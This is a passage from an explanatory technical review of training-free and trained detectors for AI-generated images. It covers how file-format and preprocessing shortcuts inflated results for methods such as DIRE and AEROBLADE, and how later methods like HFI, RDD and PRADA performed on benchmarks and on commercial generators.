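In the Bochum test, DIRE's average precision was between 0.457 and 0.513, and at a 5% false-alarm rate it caught none of the generated images. It labelled nearly everything as generated, including the photographs. Ricker and colleagues looked through the published code and data and found that the program saved each difference image in the same file format as its original. The photographs were JPEGs, so their difference images went through lossy JPEG compression, while those of the generated images were saved as lossless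 PNGs.

The team ran two experiments to find out whether this mattered. The first used the published test data. With the files as supplied, four versions of the classifier were 99.6% to 100% accurate, including one that was tested on two sets of images. The researchers then converted the generated images' difference files to JPEG, at the same quality as the real images' files. Accuracy fell to between 50.0% and 50.2%, and the classifiers labelled nearly every image as real.

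This result alone does not show that the classifiers were detecting the file format, because compression might have destroyed a genuine trace of generation. In the second experiment, the team took 1,000 difference images, all from generated pictures, and labelled half of them "real". With every file in PNG format, three versions of the classifier were about 50% accurate, as expected with meaningless labels. After the team converted only the "real" half to JPEG, accuracy rose to at least 99.7%, so the classifiers were detecting the file format.

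This may also explain one of DIRE's more impressive results. A version that Wang and colleagues trained on images from StyleGAN, a GAN, was still 97.9% accurate on diffusion images. A classifier that responds to file format would do well whichever generator supplied its training images. Reconstruction with a diffusion model might still be useful, but the published results are not good evidence for it. Ricker and colleagues call for new experiments with consistent formats, and suggest compressing the generated images in the same way as the photographs before computing the differences. *RA-Det* (2026) likewise attributes DIRE's high scores largely to format, and reports that they drop substantially once the formats match.

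The problem extends beyond DIRE. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists six datasets that pair photographs that had been JPEG-compressed with generated images in PNG format. One is the set of bedroom images from the Bochum group's first diffusion study, so differences in compression may partly explain the near-perfect scores of the detectors retrained in that study.

To see whether classifiers use this cue, Grommelt and colleagues trained one on such data and gave it uncompressed photographs of faces. It classified 80% of them as real, rising to 95% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression. Photographs contain no traces of generation for compression to destroy, so the classifier must have treated compression as a sign of a real image. Removing the differences in compression and size from the training data raised accuracy on unfamiliar generators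 by more than 11 percentage points.

Some later work has kept the mismatch in file formats but checked for its effect. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images*, which builds on DIRE, used JPEG photographs and PNG fakes in its main experiments. In a further test, a version trained only on PNG files still performed well on both formats.

### Why more denoising did not help

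DIRE's failure did not settle whether a full reconstruction could improve AEROBLADE. The team tested this with 250 images each from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. They encoded each image, ran the matching diffusion model backwards for some number of steps out of 50, denoised the result for the same number of steps, and decoded it.

Average precision was almost the same with one or two steps as with the autoencoder alone, but it fell noticeably with more steps, especially for the later LPIPS layers. One likely reason, which the team did not test, is that running the model backwards is only approximate. Each extra step can then add errors to the copy of a generated image, and AEROBLADE relies on that copy having a small error. The extra steps also take more computing time and require the weights of the denoising network, which a company is less likely to publish than the autoencoder.

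### Where in the image the difference lies

AEROBLADE can also produce a map of the error. LPIPS normally averages over all positions in a layer, and skipping that step leaves a separate value for each part of the image.

To see what affects the error, Ricker and colleagues cut the images into overlapping patches of 128 by 128 pixels. They measured each patch's complexity by its file size after JPEG compression, since a plain wall compresses to a smaller file than a leafy tree. The error rose with complexity in photographs, but much less in generated images. The errors of the two kinds of image therefore differ most in detailed areas, while plain patches have a low error in both.

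Simple images are easy to reconstruct whether they are real or generated, which makes simple generated images, such as logos, harder to detect. The team argues that these do less harm than complex, photorealistic ones. AEROBLADE can also mistake a photograph with little fine detail for a generated image, and Pandey later confirmed that this happens with blurred photographs.

The error map can show where someone has altered part of a photograph. Ricker and colleagues replaced a random rectangle in real images with content from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 made for inpainting, or filling in gaps. The new region had unusually low error in the maps, and it stood out most clearly where the surroundings were complex. They showed this only through example pictures and left measuring how accurately the maps locate an edit to future work.

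### Compression, cropping, blur and noise

Ordinary image processing tends to destroy fine detail. The team processed 250 real and 250 generated images with JPEG compression at qualities from 90 down to 50, cropping followed by enlargement to the original size, blur, and random noise, each at five strengths.

AEROBLADE's average precision fell, but in most settings it stayed above that of Gragnaniello2021 and of the detector by Ojha and colleagues. The detector by Corvi and colleagues was more robust. They had trained it on processed images from a latent diffusion model, so its training data included similar damage.

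Processing the images harmed detection much less with the fourth LPIPS layer than with the second, possibly because the fourth layer's activations depend on larger areas of the image. AEROBLADE became more robust when the researchers picked the best layer for each type and strength of processing. They acknowledge that this gives it an unfair advantage, since a user would not know how an image had been processed. They suggest that a more robust distance measure, or a small classifier trained on the reconstruction errors, might help.

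### Publishing only the autoencoder

AEROBLADE works best with the autoencoder of the model that made the image, which is the main limit that Ricker and colleagues acknowledge. They consider this manageable because the most widely used latent diffusion models are public and developers of closed models often borrow from them, as Midjourney's seem to have done. They are "convinced" that a large enough collection of autoencoders would cover most models that matter in practice. The evidence for this is limited, since they tested only three autoencoders and seven generators, and six of the generators matched one of Stable Diffusion's autoencoders.

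Fischer's group also suggests that the developer of a new latent diffusion model could help by publishing its autoencoder while keeping the denoising network, usually the more valuable part, private. Anyone could then add the autoencoder to AEROBLADE's list. This requires no changes to the model or its training data, unlike most other ways of making a model's images recognisable.

The developer would have to publish the exact decoder in use because, as Pandey found, detection with even a near-identical version can miss most of the images. The proposal also would not work for generators without an autoencoder. And someone could use a published autoencoder to discredit a genuine photograph, since a single pass through it would make the photograph look generated.

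## How well does the approach carry over to other generators and processed images?

In its original test, AEROBLADE detected 96% to 100% of generated images at a 5% false-alarm rate. It did far worse in November 2026, when Pandey ran it on three public benchmarks with the same three autoencoders and LPIPS layer. One benchmark, GenImage, combines ImageNet photographs with images from eight older generators. Synthbuster has images that nine generators made from descriptions of photographs in the RAISE collection. Chameleon has real and generated images from the web.

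| Benchmark | Generated images caught at 5% false alarms | Slightly blurred photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| Synthbuster | 8.9% | 25.0% |
| Chameleon | 5.2% | 22.9% |

Flagging 5% of images at random would catch 5% of the generated ones, so AEROBLADE did no better than chance on Chameleon and only a little better on Synthbuster. The last column shows how often AEROBLADE, at the same threshold, mistakes photographs with little fine detail for generated images.

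Pandey's tests differed from the original tests in at least four ways. They included GANs, diffusion models that work on pixels, and closed services, and AEROBLADE had no matching autoencoder for many of these. Pandey re-saved the GenImage and Synthbuster images as lightly compressed JPEGs so that file format would not reveal which images were generated. AEROBLADE received a crop of at most 256 by 256 pixels, whereas Ricker and colleagues had used 512 by 512. The photographs also came from other collections, and those in Synthbuster were large camera pictures that Pandey shrank to the size of the generated images.

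Missing autoencoders probably explain part of the loss on GenImage, where AEROBLADE caught 71% to 84% of the images from most generators but only 10% from the worst one. They cannot explain the result on Synthbuster, because AEROBLADE caught at most 7% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.3, 1.4 and 2 even though it had their autoencoders. Compression is not the main cause either, because on the original, uncompressed files it still caught only 10.8% of all Synthbuster images and 7.0% to 8.5% of those from the three Stable Diffusion versions.

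Nobody has separated the effects of the crop and the photographs, but an earlier test suggests at least one matters a lot. In *HFI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) ran AEROBLADE on Synthbuster with mostly 512-pixel crops and without shrinking the photographs. AEROBLADE's average precision was 0.96 to 0.97 on the same three Stable Diffusion versions, which normally accompanies a detection rate far higher than 7%. On the commercial generators Firefly and DALL-E 3, whose autoencoders it lacked, average precision was only 0.58.

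A third test gave a result in between. In *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for running many detectors, AEROBLADE's average precision was 0.73 to 0.81 on three sets of images from an early latent diffusion model.

### Preprocessing can change the verdict

In June 2026 Zhou and Wang measured how much such choices matter by keeping the images fixed and changing one setting at a time. They used 800 photographs, 100 images from each of seven GenImage generators, and a single Stable Diffusion autoencoder. Switching the network inside LPIPS from AlexNet to VGG16 raised the overall AUROC from 0.740 to 0.825.

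How they prepared the images mattered even more. They either resized every image to 512 pixels or took a crop at its original resolution. With VGG16, resizing gave an AUROC of 0.911 on images from BigGAN, a GAN, and cropping gave 0.528. On Midjourney images, cropping did better, with 0.989 against 0.834 for resizing. BigGAN's images are only 128 pixels wide, so enlarging them makes them smooth, and that alone probably makes them easy to distinguish from photographs.

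Heavy JPEG compression could even appear to improve detection. With AlexNet and resizing, it raised AUROC from 0.740 to 0.762. GenImage's photographs were already JPEGs, so compressing them again changed them less than the generated PNGs. When Zhou and Wang re-saved all the images as high-quality JPEGs before compressing them heavily, the improvement halved, and nearly all of the rest came from BigGAN.

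### Small changes to the decoder

Pandey tested how exactly the autoencoder has to match the generator, using a training-free score called Déjà VAE, which replaces LPIPS with DINOv3, a large image-recognition network. The network describes an image $v$ and its autoencoder copy $\tilde v$ by two lists of numbers, $\phi(v)$ and $\phi(\tilde v)$, and the score measures how closely they agree:

$$s(v) = -\log\big(1-\cos(\phi(v),\phi(\tilde v))\big)$$

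A high score means the copy has hardly changed, which suggests a generated image. For the test below, Pandey combined scores from several layers of the network and used 200 uncompressed images per generator, with 200 photographs of matching size. The figures are detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate for the Déjà VAE score, not AEROBLADE's.

| Images from | Exact decoder | Near-identical version |
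|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 99.5% | 21.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.0% | 26.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95.0% | 16.0% |
| SDXL | 100% | 7.0% |

SDXL is a later and larger Stable Diffusion model. Pandey had predicted that its autoencoder would detect its images, but it detected only 7% of them. The official SDXL repository holds two versions of the autoencoder with slightly different weights, and the second detected every image. Pandey found this match only after seeing the first result, but the difference is too large to be chance. AEROBLADE's score also depends on the autoencoder version. It detected 90% of the Stable Diffusion 1.4 images from GenImage with the original decoder and 33% with the fine-tuned one that Stable Diffusion 2 uses.

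A high detection rate does not prove that the autoencoder used for detection made the images. When Pandey cropped the photographs instead of shrinking them, an SDXL autoencoder detected 81% of Stable Diffusion 2's images, although Stable Diffusion 2's own autoencoder detected 94.5%. DALL-E 3's images were harder to detect. With shrunken photographs, the decoder OpenAI released for DALL-E 3 detected only 34.5% of them. That decoder adds random noise, so it cannot return exactly the same image twice, and the commercial service may not run the released version.

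A collection of autoencoders would therefore need every version in use, but adding more can make detection worse. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (August 2026), Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer combined the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, a newer family of generators. On unaltered images, the combination sometimes did worse than the best single autoencoder. They suggest this is probably because the two newer autoencoders reproduce images more accurately in general, which makes AEROBLADE's rule of keeping the smallest error less reliable. They also found that deliberately altered images can defeat reconstruction-based detectors.

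### Shortcuts in GenImage and Chameleon

Differences between the real and generated files can make an autoencoder seem to detect images it had no part in making. GenImage's original files are JPEGs for the photographs and PNGs for the fakes. On these files, the Déjà VAE score with Kandinsky's autoencoder flagged 90% to 97% of the images from generators that use Stable Diffusion 1's autoencoder. After Pandey re-saved every image as a JPEG, it flagged 16% to 25%. Good results on GenImage's original files are therefore weak evidence that a method has found a particular decoder's trace.

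Chameleon has an even simpler shortcut, since a detector could separate its real and generated images almost perfectly by width alone. All 14,863 real images are exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated images is.

Most detectors resize or crop their input, so they hardly benefit from a difference in dimensions between real and generated images. Pandey made a version in which the generated images had the same dimensions as the real ones, and a control that added the same resizing and compression without matching the dimensions. The extra processing lowered detection rates by 5 to 11 points, while matching the dimensions lowered them by at most about 4. Good results on Chameleon therefore depend mainly on a detector still working after web processing. None of the autoencoders Pandey tried detected more than 37% of Chameleon's generated images.

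### Correcting for plain images: HFI and RDD

Choi, Park and colleagues trace many of AEROBLADE's mistakes to photographs with plain backgrounds. Their method, HFI, subtracts the reconstruction error of a blurred copy:

$$\mathrm{HFI}_i(x) = \Delta_i(x) - \Delta_i(F(x))$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the reconstruction error with autoencoder $i$, as in AEROBLADE, and $F$ is a light blur. A plain background adds about the same amount to both terms, so its effect largely cancels. Blurring a photograph removes detail that the autoencoder could not restore, so the second term is much smaller than the first. Blurring a generated image moves it away from what the decoder produced, so its error may rise. HFI flags images with a low score and, like AEROBLADE, keeps the lowest score from several autoencoders.

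HFI raised mean average precision on GenImage from AEROBLADE's 0.935 to 0.977. The largest gain, from 0.723 to 0.905, was on VQDM, a diffusion model with a different kind of autoencoder. On Synthbuster, the mean rose only from 0.796 to 0.825, and the result for Firefly stayed at 0.58. Because HFI relies on fine detail, it performs worse on heavily compressed images. Blurring every image before computing the score makes it more robust.

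A partly overlapping team extended HFI in a method called RDD, presented at CVPR 2026. Choi, Lee and colleagues, in *A Debiased Reconstruction-based Framework for Training-Free Detection of AI-Generated Images*, add a comparison with a rotated copy:

$$S_{\text{rot}}(x) = \Delta(x) - \lambda\,\Delta(T(x)), \qquad S_{\text{image}}(x) = S_{\text{rot}}(x) - S_{\text{rot}}(F(x))$$

$T$ rotates the image by 90 degrees and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Rotation preserves a plain background but makes a generated image harder for the decoder to reproduce. For its second part, $S_{\text{latent}}$, RDD adds a little noise to the image's latent representation, measures how well a diffusion model predicts that noise, and compares the result with the same measurement on a rotated latent. The final score is $S_{\text{image}} \times S_{\text{latent}}^2$.

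RDD's mean AUROC on GenImage was 0.981, compared with 0.932 for AEROBLADE. On the bedroom images from the Bochum group's first diffusion study, which come from GANs and early diffusion models, it was 0.940 compared with 0.476. The gain on the bedrooms came from $S_{\text{latent}}$, which scored 0.963 alone, while $S_{\text{image}}$, which uses the blurred and rotated copies, scored only 0.464. Extending the method to generators without a matching autoencoder therefore required running a diffusion model's denoising network, which AEROBLADE avoids. Both benchmarks pair JPEG photographs with PNG fakes, so compression may have inflated the scores.

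### Training on photographs and their copies

Another approach is to train a detector on photographs and their autoencoder copies, using the copies in place of generated images. A photograph and its copy show the same scene, so the detector cannot learn to tell them apart by subject.

Pandey trained a small classifier on DINOv3 features from 5,000 photographs and their copies. The training data also included blurred photographs labelled "real", to stop the classifier from treating smoothness as a sign of generation. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 87.5% of GenImage's generated images. SimLBR, a detector trained on 162,000 generated images, caught 85.3%. Pandey's classifier flagged 5.0% of slightly blurred photographs, compared with 29.8% when it was trained without the blurred examples.

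The advantage did not hold in every test. On Synthbuster, Pandey's classifier caught 84.5% and SimLBR 80.3% when the photographs were shrunk to match the generated images. When the photographs were cropped instead, SimLBR did better, with 77.9% against 68.2%. SimLBR also did better on Chameleon, with 84.0% against 33.9%.

Image processing again explains part of the difference. A mild blur reduced the classifier's detection rate on a GenImage sample from 87.9% to 61.1%, while SimLBR's fell from 85.8% to 77.7%. Training on resized and compressed images improved detection of similarly processed images in a controlled test but did not improve results on Chameleon.

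The trace may be more useful as a supplement. Pandey added SimLBR's score to that of a second classifier, which compares each image with its copy. Together they caught 91.5% on GenImage, 91.9% on Synthbuster with shrunken photographs and 87.1% on Chameleon, each more than SimLBR alone.

### PRADA and autoregressive generators

Autoregressive generators also have decoders, but AEROBLADE's idea works unevenly on them. When Damm and colleagues used these models' own autoencoders, AEROBLADE's mean AUROC was 0.944 on text-to-image models and 0.820 on class-to-image models, which take a category such as "goldfish" instead of a prompt. On two versions of one class-to-image model, RAR, it was at chance. Their own method, PRADA, uses the probabilities that the generator assigns to an image's tokens:

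1. The generator's tokenizer converts the image into tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$. For a text-to-image model, a captioning program also writes a prompt $c$ that describes the image.
2. The generator calculates the probability of each token twice, with and without the prompt. PRADA takes the logarithm of the ratio:

$$r_t = \log\frac{p(x_t\mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}$$

3. A tiny network with 321 adjustable numbers converts each ratio into a score, and PRADA averages the scores. Another adjustable number sets the balance between the two probabilities. If the model generates an image at successively finer scales, PRADA also learns a weight for each scale.
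4. PRADA repeats this for every candidate generator and attributes the image to the one with the highest score. If no score is above zero, it treats the image as real or as the work of an unknown model.

The ratio alone is unreliable because its meaning changes from model to model. For some generators, low ratios are typical of real images, but for LlamaGen-XL, large negative ratios occur mostly in generated ones, and the plain ratio's AUROC was 0.360, worse than guessing. PRADA therefore calibrates a separate scoring function for each model, using 250 real and 250 generated images. This calibration is a small amount of training, so PRADA is not strictly training-free.

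PRADA's mean AUROC was 0.937 on eight class-to-image models and 0.994 on four text-to-image models. It assigned the right source, or correctly assigned none, to 88.0% of images in the first group and 96.3% in the second. Some trained detectors were better at telling real images from generated ones. B-Free, which is trained on photographs and versions of them that a diffusion model has partly repainted, reached 0.981 and 0.998, although it was not designed for autoregressive images. PRADA's advantages are that it identifies the source and needs few examples.

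Cropping and added noise quickly reduced PRADA's performance on class-to-image models, but its performance on text-to-image models remained high in most tests. The main restriction is that PRADA needs access to token probabilities from every candidate model. Computing them takes about as much work as generating an image. Each additional model may also add false alarms, but Damm and colleagues have not yet measured this effect for large collections.

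### The commercial generators of 2026

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of AEROBLADE, HFI, RDD or PRADA on that year's commercial image generators. PRADA cannot run on a service that keeps its token probabilities private. The other three could still run, but without the service's own autoencoder they would need a similar one.

Trained detectors have had very uneven results on these commercial generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested B-Free on them, both as published and after retraining on newer data that included none of these generators. Images from OpenAI's GPT-Image models were the hardest to detect.

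| Images from | B-Free's accuracy as published | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3, for comparison | 98.9% | 94.9% |
| Midjourney 7 | 77.0% | 89.5% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 60.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 72.1% | 76.4% |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Seedream (ByteDance) | 96.9% | 95.1% |

A detector that works well on one version of an image generator may do worse on the next. The published B-Free was 98.5% accurate on Midjourney 5, 88.5% on version 6.1 and 77.0% on version 7. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, also found that existing detectors do worse on images from GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2 than on older benchmarks.

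Processing makes images from recent generators even harder to detect. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) collected images from 42 modern generators and applied one to five kinds of processing to each test image, including compression, blur and noise. One of the detectors they tested, DRCT, is trained on photographs and copies reconstructed by a diffusion model. For open-source generators in the hardest part of the test, its AUROC was 0.656 on clean images and 0.535 on processed ones. Retraining on the new collection raised these figures to 0.826 and 0.685. The best conventional detector without retraining reached only 0.550 on the processed images, and the best retrained one reached 0.752.

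Generators that share an autoencoder can still differ in how easily trained detectors identify their images. Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo use FLUX's autoencoder, but the retrained detectors identified their images less reliably than FLUX.1-dev's. Gushchin and colleagues did not run AEROBLADE on these three generators, so whether its score would carry over between them remains untested.
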